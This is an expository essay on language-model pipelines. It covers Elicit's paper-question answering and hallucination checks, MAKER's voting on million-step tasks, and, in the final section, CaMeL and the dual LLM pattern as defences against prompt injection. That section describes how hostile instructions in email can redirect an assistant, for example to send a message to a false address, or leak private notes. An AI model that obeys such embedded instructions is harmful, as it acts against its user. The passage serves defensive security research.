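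Elicit later answered questions from the full text of a paper too, with a design that Reppert and colleagues call *select-then-generate*. A small model scores every paragraph for its relevance to the question. The program puts the top paragraph into a prompt for a larger model, with the paper's title and the question. The instructions tell the model to keep to what the excerpt supports, and to say so if the excerpt doesn't mention the answer. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the paragraphs, $q$ for the question and $r$ for the relevance score,

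$$s = \arg\max_{x_j} r(q, x_j), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid q, s, \text{title})$$

Unlike the inference call in Selection-Inference, the answering call receives the question, and nothing prevents it from using what the model learned in training. But it receives only one paragraph from the body of the paper, so anything the answer takes from the body must come from that paragraph, and a user who wants to check the answer knows where to look. Ought advised users to check answers this way and to treat Elicit's output as about 80–90% accurate.

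### Locating the failing step

Reppert and colleagues improved this pipeline by *iterated decomposition*, a loop in which a developer keeps finding the step that causes the most trouble and working on it:

1. Write the simplest program that splits the task into steps.
2. Run it on a set of papers for which the right answers are known.
3. Compare its answers with the right ones.
4. Look through the record of each failed run to find the step that went wrong.
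5. Change that step, for example by splitting it further, rewording its prompt or adding worked examples, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the program is good enough or the developer runs out of time or money. The loop depends on reliable answers to compare with, which were expensive to produce. For the clinical trials, two paid workers each wrote an answer and an Ought employee decided on the final one, usually after making substantial changes.

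For step 4, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source viewer for the traces of language-model programs. ICE records the inputs and outputs of the functions in a run, including every prompt. Some of the programs made hundreds or thousands of calls, far too many to read in order. ICE shows the recorded calls as a tree that the developer can expand, and as a table for comparing many calls to the same function. Clicking on a call shows its exact prompt and marks in colour the text that the program inserted, so the developer can see what the call received from earlier steps.

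If a pipeline gives a wrong answer about a paper, the developer can open the trace and see which paragraph it used. If that paragraph doesn't contain the answer, the selection step failed. Otherwise, the fault is in the answering call.

### Did the trial use a placebo?

Ought's most detailed example concerns randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign participants to groups called arms and treat each arm differently. One arm may get a placebo, an imitation of the treatment without its active ingredient. The pipeline had to determine whether a trial used a placebo (classification) and, if so, what the placebo was (description).

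The original pipeline correctly classified whether a trial had a placebo in 71% of 48 test trials, but a program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%. All 14 errors were missed placebos, so the pipeline recognised only 6 of the 20 trials that had one. It described the placebo correctly in 25% of those 20 trials.

The traces showed that selection had failed in all 14 cases. In 10 of them, the chosen paragraph had no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering call didn't conclude that the trial had used one. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, for example, the program picked a paragraph comparing outcomes in the vitamin C and placebo groups. The description of the placebo, a sugar solution without the vitamin, was elsewhere in the paper.

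Reppert and colleagues then considered how they themselves looked for a placebo when reading a paper, and wrote a program with two branches. One branch identifies the trial's arms and asks whether any of them looks like a placebo. To find the relevant paragraphs, it has the model compare them two at a time. The other branch goes through the paper and asks the same question about each paragraph separately. A simplified run on a trial of azithromycin, an antibiotic, goes like this:

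| Branch | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | What were the arms? | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Arms | Do any of the arms look like placebos? | Yes |
| Arms | Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Arms | Was there a placebo, based on the arms? | Unclear |
| Paragraphs | Was there a placebo, according to this paragraph? | "Yes" for one, "Unclear" for another, and so on |
| Paragraphs | Was there a placebo, based on all paragraphs? | Yes |
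| Both | Was there a placebo? | Yes |

Fixed rules combine the results. If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the paragraph branch returns "No". Otherwise, a single "Yes" is enough for the branch to return "Yes". The final answer is "Yes" if either branch returns "Yes" and the other doesn't contradict it.

To describe the placebo, the program ranks the paragraphs again and gives the model several of the best ones, because papers often spread this information over more than one place. These are the results on test papers that the developers had not used while designing the program:

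| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-generate | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| New program | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The arms branch contributed almost nothing to the 98%. Every time it identified a likely placebo arm, it returned "Unclear", because it also answered that participants could have worked out their group. That answer was plainly wrong for the azithromycin trial, since the prompt for that step included the fact that the placebo came in an identical bottle. The final answer was still right because an "Unclear" from one branch leaves the decision to the other, and the paragraph branch was correct. A developer who looked only at final answers would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and someone reading one successful trace might have wrongly credited the careful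 questions about arms.

The keyword rule uses no language model. It classifies a trial as having no placebo if the paper contains a term such as "open-label", which means that participants knew what they were getting. Otherwise it looks for "placebo" and similar words, and uses the first sentence with a match as the description. It classified 45 trials correctly, and the new program classified 47 correctly. Both search the whole paper, while the original pipeline answered from one paragraph. Most of the improvement in classification therefore probably came from reading more of the paper, and little from better reasoning.

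The model was much more useful for describing the placebo. The keyword rule got only 2 of 20 right, the original pipeline got 5, and the new program got 13. With so few trials, the size of the improvement over the original pipeline is uncertain.

### Missed evidence

In the second case study, also on clinical trials, the program had to list the experiments in each paper and the arms of each experiment, then report *adherence*, or how well the participants in each arm kept to the treatment. The best version raised accuracy from 40% to 70% on experiments (sample of 50), from 55% to 86% on arms (sample of 50), and from 53% to 70% on adherence (sample of 135 arms).

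The papers reported adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, more than the original pipeline. That pipeline answered "not mentioned" for 51 of those 56 arms. In all 51 cases, the selected paragraph did not contain the answer, so the answering call was right about the text it had received. The pipeline's mistake was to conclude from that one paragraph that the whole paper did not report adherence.

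An answer tied to a passage is much easier to check when it gives information from the paper than when it reports that the information is missing. If Elicit states an adherence rate, the user can compare it with the passage. If Elicit reports that the paper doesn't mention adherence, the user has to search the whole paper, which is the work Elicit was supposed to save.

Even when Reppert and colleagues gave the answering call the right paragraphs, accuracy rose only to 77%. Sometimes the paragraphs didn't make sense without the surrounding text. More often, the model left out details that the experts wanted. For one trial in nursing homes, it reported that compliance was good but omitted the average daily intake of about 400 kcal. Everything in such an answer is supported, so checking its claims against the source would not reveal the omission.

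To improve selection, Reppert and colleagues used the answering model itself as the ranker. The program gives it a paragraph and the question, and computes how probable it finds one particular reply, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If $w_1, \dots, w_t$ are the tokens of that sentence, the score of paragraph $x$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(w_i \mid x, q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

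A low score means that the model finds the sentence unlikely, so the paragraph probably does have something to say about the question. The program keeps every paragraph that scores below a threshold. On adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs that it found rose from 9% to 76%, and the accuracy of the final answers from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples to the answering prompt, so that the model could see how much detail to include, brought accuracy to 70%. The mistakes also changed:

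| Mistake on adherence | Original pipeline | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed information that was in the paper | 51 | 18 |
| Gave an answer when the paper had none | 6 | 12 |
| Invented information | 4 | 0 |
| Left out details | 3 | 0 |
| Added irrelevant information | 1 | 6 |
| Answered a different question | 0 | 4 |

Invented information was rare at first and then disappeared, while missed information remained the most common mistake. With more paragraphs to work from, the model also gave more irrelevant answers. For one trial whose paper had no information about adherence, it answered that 149 children had entered the study and that the researchers followed each of them for two years. Based on the counts, even the best version probably gave a fully correct answer for only about half of the 56 arms whose papers reported adherence.

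Adding steps sometimes lowered accuracy. In one variant, the model looked at the selected paragraphs together and discarded those that seemed unnecessary, which lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. In another, it inserted explanations in square brackets to make each paragraph understandable on its own. This raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 65% but lowered accuracy on adherence to 54%. The insertions also weaken the link to the source, because the answering call receives a mixture of the paper's words and the model's. Reppert and colleagues looked at some of the insertions but didn't measure how accurate they were.

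The third case study tested the improvements in another field, using 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions that language-processing researchers wrote about papers in their field. Accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with the new selection method, and to 69% with worked examples added. The best version on adherence beat six others on a single test set, so some of its lead could have been luck, though its success on QASPER makes this less likely. However, the same selection method lowered accuracy on the placebo task, to 65% for classification and 10% for description. A developer therefore needs more known answers to check whether a repair works for a new kind of question.

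### Checking an answer claim by claim

A program can also look for unsupported claims after the model has written its answer. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, described such a check for summaries of academic papers. One call splits a summary into separate claims, and further calls judge each claim against the sources. A claim is a *hallucination* if the supplied sources don't back it, even if it happens to be true. If $P_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to claim $i$ being correct, the probability for the whole summary is

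$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

This treats the claims as independent. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being correct, the summary has only about a 60% chance of being entirely correct. The program flags a summary when that chance is too low.

George and Stuhlmüller tried this on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a test in which half of the summaries contain a subtle fabrication. With ChatGPT, the weaker model, checking claims in separate calls was 71.2% accurate, compared with 63.3% when one call listed and checked all the claims and 61.2% for an ordinary chain of thought. With GPT-4, the method's lead over chain of thought was less than a point, 76.2% to 75.5%.

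George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 real searches from Elicit and had models summarise eight abstracts for each, with a citation for every claim. Each checking call received one sentence and only the abstracts it cited. They reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's judgements and agreed with all of its acceptances but only 66% of its rejections. They scaled down the automatic counts of unsupported claims accordingly, which gave an average of 0.84 per summary for GPT-4 and 1.55 for Claude 2.

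According to one summary, a 2002 paper found that patients of certain British family doctors waited less time for treatment. The paper's abstract described the question but not the result. Other summaries exaggerated a finding, or cited two papers for a claim that only one supported. All these citations lead to real papers on the right subject, so a reader who only glanced at the source could easily accept them. Contractors without specialist knowledge agreed on which claims were unsupported only 38% of the time.

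The same checks can guide repairs. When the program gave the model its objections and had it revise the summary, the estimate fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4 and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. Simply asking GPT-4 to find and correct its own mistakes raised the automatic count from 1.55 to 2.13. The reductions may be somewhat overstated, because an automatic checker also produced the counts after revision, and a summary rewritten to meet the checker's objections is more likely to pass.

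### Later measurements

When recent tools extract single facts from papers, they seldom invent anything but more often leave something out. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) with pairs of human reviewers on 30 articles from three systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and combine all the research on a question. Each tool had to extract three items per article: the participants' characteristics, the study design and a result specific to the review.

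| Outcome of 90 extractions | Elicit | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Found all relevant data | 80 | 76 |
| Left out some or all of it | 6 | 11 |
| Included incorrect data | 4 | 3 |

Three of Elicit's four incorrect extractions included at least one value that appeared nowhere in the article, so linking answers to a source did not prevent made-up values. Elicit, though specialised, did not do significantly better than a general chatbot with the article uploaded. The tests took place in July 2024, and both tools have changed since.

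*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews* reports a similar pattern from a two-year research programme. The extracted data were 98–100% accurate but only 85–98% complete. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. Missing non-significant findings is particularly worrying, because a review that omits results showing no clear effect can make a treatment look better than it is.

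Elicit's recent figures for extracting single facts from papers are also good. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (November 2026), Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at Pfizer and Elicit compared Elicit's workflow with published reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful medical reviews. Extraction was 95.6% accurate on 319 tasks from 28 reviews. Elicit also cites a randomised trial with 5,100 data points in which 1.0% of its extractions were hallucinations, about the same rate as for experienced human reviewers.

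But Tang and colleagues tested each stage separately, and a paper that an early stage misses never reaches extraction. The search found 95.0% of the studies in the average review. Screening of abstracts then kept 96.9% of relevant papers and screening of full texts 99.5%. If the losses are independent, a complete run would keep

$$0.950 \times 0.969 \times 0.995 \approx 0.916$$

or about 92% of the relevant studies. Search results also depend heavily on the test. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, an earlier evaluation with four reviews, Elicit found as few as 25.5% of the included studies, though it also found some that the original searches had missed.

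Longer texts have many more unsupported claims than single extractions. In *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, a test from late 2025, Elicit had models write reports based on research papers. It rated 62% of Opus 4.5's claims as well supported and 31% as poorly supported. For Sonnet 4.5, previously the best model for this task, the figures were 54% and 40%. When answering questions about papers, Opus 4.5 was 96.5% accurate, but only 76% of its answers were accurate, supported and direct. An answer can therefore be right but lack the evidence a user needs to confirm it. The post gives no sample sizes and doesn't define "well supported", so these figures are only a rough guide.

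The gap may exist partly because an extracted value usually comes from one place in one paper, while a sentence in a report may combine several papers and add an interpretation. *How Are Citations Wrong* (2026) sorts the resulting mismatches into categories, including wrong numbers or names, reversed findings, claims broader than the evidence, and sources that support only part of the sentence or none of it. Someone who checks only that a source exists and is on the right subject would miss all of these.

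Automatic graders can also miss citation errors. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) tested eight models on 6,211 questions about 494 papers. Some questions had no answer in the paper, and models got credit for declining to answer them based on the text. A language-model grader gave all eight models similar scores, but a fixed program that compared their citations with acceptable passages found substantial differences. A developer who relied on the language-model grader could therefore choose a model whose answers read well but often cite the wrong passages.

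Removing an unsupported claim is safer than rewriting it, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Retrieval-augmented generation is the general name for systems that search a collection of documents and put the results in the model's prompt. The study compared a program that could only delete claims with one that could also rewrite them, and had three models judge which answers still contained hallucinations. The table shows how far each repair lowered the share of such answers, in percentage points:

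| Judge | Deletion only | Rewriting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.2 | 28.4 |
| Llama | 26.1 | 20.9 |
| Gemma | 4.3 | 1.5 |

Deletion did better according to every judge, but the judges disagreed so much about the size of the effect that no individual figure means much. Deleting a claim can also remove accurate information, as happened when one claim combined an unsupported date with a detail that the source did support. A program may therefore score well on unsupported claims by leaving out more of what is true.

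### Elicit in 2026

Elicit became a separate company and now offers both fixed and flexible pipelines. Its systematic reviews still follow a set order of searching, screening, extracting and reporting. The program saves a reason and supporting quotations for each screening decision, and links every extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from. In its May 2026 announcement, Elicit connects this design with its earlier work on factored verification and process supervision, which means checking the steps of a task and not just its result.

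For more open questions, Elicit offers a Research Agent that writes its own plan and carries it out. The agent can search the web, company announcements and regulatory documents as well as academic papers, and can run up to ten sub-agents at once on separate parts of a question. Users can watch it work and open the source behind each citation. They also choose its level of effort, and at lower settings it reads fewer sources and checks its own reasoning less. According to its help pages, Elicit has retired its separate tools for finding papers, extracting data and chatting with papers, and directs users of those tools to the agent.

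When Elicit launched the current version in August 2026, it said the agent had built-in guidance on reasoning and "process verification". On the company's own test of advice about drug development, the agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max.

Elicit tells users that it prefers giving no answer to giving a wrong one, and that its tool can still miss the nuance of a paper. In a systematic review, a user who suspects an omission can look up why the program excluded a particular paper. With the agent, a paper may be missing because the model never ran the search that would have found it.

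## MAKER: a million small steps with voting

Some tasks consist of thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for such tasks called MAKER. It makes a separate model call for each step, repeats the call several times and takes a vote on the answers. Using a small OpenAI model, MAKER solved a puzzle that requires 1,048,575 moves, and the solution contained no errors.

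### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened at the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without an error is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain is free of error only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the length of chain that a model completes with probability $s$:

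$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$), a chain can have about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A chain of 1,048,575 steps would need a per-step error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

In practice, the error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then sent one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Inserting wrong totals into the conversation history caused the models to make more mistakes later. Models trained to reason largely avoided this effect.

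### One move per call

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that leading reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, to rule out memorised solutions. The drop in accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

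Each MAKER call receives the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model writes some reasoning, then a move and the position that results. The program copies the winning move and position into the next prompt and leaves out the reasoning. With $y_i$ for the move and position at step $i$, and leaving the voting aside, a run factorises as

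$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid y_0) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{i-1})$$

Each call therefore receives only the last move and position from earlier steps, not a history of mistakes. As the number of disks grew, the calls' error rate stayed about the same. But the model, not ordinary code, works out each new position, so a wrong position that wins the vote becomes the starting point for all later steps.

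### The voting formula

The program keeps sampling replies to the same prompt until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the position match exactly.

Suppose there are only two candidates, the correct answer with probability $p$ and one wrong answer with probability $1-p$. If the correct answer wins after the wrong one has received $w$ votes, it has $w+k$ votes, and that sequence of votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{w+k}p^w$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $w$ is, so the odds of a correct result are the same. As a probability, this is

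$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The whole run succeeds with this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For $p = 0.99$ and the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that the whole run succeeds | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
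| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead $k$ from 3 to 4 takes a third more calls, and the run goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The size of the steps matters much more. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, two samples would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call, assuming 99% accuracy per move.

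The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that there is one rival answer, that the correct answer is the likelier of the two, and that $p$ is the same for every step. A single rival is the worst case, because several wrong answers would split the wrong votes, but the assumptions about $p$ are much less safe.

### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates by running several models on a random sample of steps with known answers. Small models without reasoning training did about as well per step as more advanced ones. Of the OpenAI models tested, o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

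About one in 1,000 ordinary-length replies from gpt-4.1-mini was wrong. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the whole run a 35% chance of success with $k = 2$ and 99.9% with $k = 3$. The researchers chose $k = 3$, which required more than 3.1 million calls.

The program also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled another. It required a move of three whole numbers and a position that contained each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues call these signs of trouble *red flags*. The error rate rose to around 10% once replies passed about 700 tokens. In one case the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1, found three "legal" moves instead of the one expected under the procedure, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit used in the early rounds.

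Long and badly formatted replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered at particular steps. If errors had been spread evenly, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole run. Without red-flagging, which discards such replies, this happened much more often.

The hardest vote was at step 10,241, where the correct answer needed 18 votes to win. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Two wrong candidates instead moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was 2, because the model had read that peg's list from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14 for the top one. They differed only in where they listed disk 13. Both passed the format check because all 20 disks were present. A few lines of code to check whether a move was legal would have rejected both.

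### Steps that most samples get wrong

Repeated calls with the same prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution changes from step to step, and at some steps a wrong answer may be the most likely. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and its only rival 60%, the correct answer wins the vote 23% of the time with $k = 3$ and less than 2% with $k = 10$. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves the general result for a vote in which the most common answer wins. As the number of votes grows, the correct answer almost surely wins if it is the most likely, and almost surely loses if some wrong answer is more likely.

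One such step in a million is enough to make the run fail, however accurate the average step is. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting design for business tasks, assumes that errors are independent, partly because each call uses a different random seed. Different seeds make the draws independent, but they don't change which answer is most likely.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, showed how soon this can happen. Their puzzle, Checkers Jumping, has $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty cell between the two colours. The player swaps the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. As in MAKER, each call received the procedure and the current position and returned one move and the new position. The program accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

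| Model | $n$ | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The method that had completed a million moves of Hanoi failed within 200 moves here. Most steps had almost no errors, but at a few, more than half of the samples were wrong. GPT-5.2's results also rise and fall sharply as the puzzle grows, so a developer who tested it at $n = 14$ would have had no warning of the failure at $n = 15$.

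The most common mistake at the hardest steps was miscopying a long block of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, since each disk in Hanoi has its own number, but they didn't test this. Their voting baseline also didn't use MAKER's red flags. They doubt that these flags would catch a mistake the model makes confidently, and a length limit probably wouldn't. But MAKER's format check counted the disks, and a similar count of checkers would have rejected a board with one missing or one too many.

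LEAD, their own method, has some calls predict several moves ahead. It first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, the program asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote on the disputed move using these longer replies. It discards any reply that contradicts a move already made. At the hardest step for GPT-5.2 with $n = 15$, an eight-move reply that started there got the move right half the time, while one that started two moves earlier almost always did. So the model could make the move, but not reliably from that starting point. For o4-mini at $n = 13$, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

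Even LEAD depends on some disagreement to trigger the longer calls. For GPT-5.2 at $n = 17$, all 17 first samples agreed on a wrong answer so often that the method would almost never have succeeded, and the researchers had to raise the number of samples to 70. Different models mostly struggled with different steps, so mixing models might prevent some of these false agreements. How much it helps depends on how correlated the models' errors still are. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are only about as informative as ten independent ones.

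### When nobody supplies the procedure

An ordinary program can solve Towers of Hanoi in a few lines. Brooker (2025) had already argued in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* that whether models can solve the puzzle unaided matters less than whether systems built with them can, which they could do by having the model write the code. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to study long chains of steps, not for its solution. Their result is strong evidence about following a known procedure but little evidence about finding one. Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

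*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) extends the evidence to a second known procedure. A model computed MD5, a standard function that turns data into a short code, through 196 dependent operations. Three separate calls carried out each operation and voted on the result. The typical mistake was subtracting the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$, and voting corrected most of the mistakes that the model hadn't already caught.

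Meyerson and colleagues made a start on the harder problem, using multiplication. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, other calls vote on the proposals, and the program repeats this on the simpler problems. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, more than it solved in a single call. But people have known how to split up multiplication for centuries, and the method was surely in the model's training data.

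Other results are less encouraging. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single models with several kinds of pipeline, including some in which a planning call first works out the steps, on questions that require combining facts. The single models did better when given the same budget of reasoning tokens.

Some tasks may have no procedure to find. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models had to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not reduce errors for the group the models represented worst. The predictions varied so little between runs that repeating the calls could correct almost no errors.

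### Checking a million steps

A person can check any move in the Hanoi record by looking at two positions and a short rule. Checking all the moves at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours of uninterrupted attention.

Random sampling helps only with common errors. If a supervisor checks 3,000 steps and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The full run of a million steps could still contain about 1,000 wrong ones. If only one step is wrong, the sample has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

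The votes are a better guide to where to look, since a supervisor can start with the steps where the samples disagreed, such as step 10,241. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly has a model compare the evidence at the points where several lines of reasoning diverge, and pick the best-supported line instead of the most popular. But a person or model that reads only the disputed steps will miss the mistakes on which every sample agreed.

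Ordinary code can check every step, including those, if someone can specify what makes a step correct. This is easy for Hanoi and MD5, but the same code could do the task without a language model. The pipeline is more useful when a step is hard to compute but easy to check, or when code can rule out some mistakes, as counting the checkers would.

Where no such rule exists, the checker has to be another model, and voting on its judgements can fail in the same way. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well models check the steps of mathematical solutions. On one measure, which used altered solutions, majority voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76% to 32% because the model repeatedly applied the same wrong test. Voting did help Qwen3-14B locate errors after further training on the task, when its remaining mistakes were more random.

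## Programs written by the model: CaMeL and recursive language models

MAKER's developers supplied the procedure, and the model only carried it out. In some other systems, the model writes the program itself. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, has a model write a complete program from the user's request before any model reads text from outside. A recursive language model, a design from later that year, writes its program one piece at a time and can revise its plan after each result.

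### CaMeL and prompt injection

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) as a defense against prompt injection for assistants that can take actions such as sending email. In a prompt injection, text that the assistant reads from a stranger contains instructions the user never gave. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the user's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as a single stream of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in the other.

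Willison, who named the problem, had proposed in 2023 to separate the two. In his *dual LLM pattern*, a privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never receives what the quarantined model writes, only a label for it, such as "summary 1", which it can pass to a tool.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its decisions as a program in a restricted version of Python. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the descriptions of the available tools, $x$ the untrusted text and $\pi$ the program. For each value $v_j$ that the program needs from the text, the quarantined model receives a short instruction $c_j$:

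$$\pi \sim p(\pi \mid u, d), \qquad v_j \sim p(v_j \mid c_j, x)$$

The untrusted text $x$ doesn't appear in the first expression, so it can't affect the program the privileged model writes. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

### A reminder to Bob

Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program could be:

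```
message ← latest_email()
address ← extract("Bob's address", message)    # quarantined model
send(to: address, text: "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The interpreter attaches tags called *capabilities* to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.

| Value | Source | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| message | The inbox | No |
| address | The quarantined model, working from the message | No |
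| Text of the reminder | The program, written from the user's request | Yes |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Here the policy allows the assistant to send email only to a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user whether to send it.

If the email contains a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it, and the dual LLM pattern alone would send the reminder there. CaMeL can't tell a false address from a new but genuine one, because both would come from the same message and carry the same tags. It would hold back both and leave the decision to the user. Like sentence labels in a connected trace, the tags establish where a value came from but not whether it is right.

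### What the separation guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that a run can only follow a plan determined by trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the run takes. For example, if a program forwards urgent messages and files the rest, a stranger can get a message forwarded by making it look urgent, but can't add a step that the program doesn't contain.

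*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs for simplified versions of both designs. In the dual LLM pattern, an injection can't add a tool call, but private information can still leak through a call the plan already makes. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. With CaMeL's tags, the reply counts as private because the notes do, so the interpreter refuses to send it, no matter what the quarantined model writes. The proofs also show that a system can safely reveal which tool it refused, but revealing the content of the refused request could leak the notes.

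The guarantee is less certain for the real system than for the simplified one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL itself has no comparable proof and that its tracking has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold when one CaMeL agent passes work to another, although their extended version restores it.

CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model is aligned and plans competently. If that model misinterprets the request, the interpreter will run the wrong program, and only the policies can stop it. On the other hand, the privileged model can't tailor its plan to the evidence, as the selection call in Selection-Inference can, because it chooses what to look up before the program reads any documents. The quarantined model could still extract facts one-sidedly, and the tags wouldn't show it.

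### Checking the program before it runs

Because the program exists before the first tool call, other software can examine it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate each CaMeL program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the program can reach and every step between them. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then tests the diagram against written rules. One rule is that a new password must always come from a trusted source:

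$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call\_update\_password} \Rightarrow \text{password\_trusted})$$

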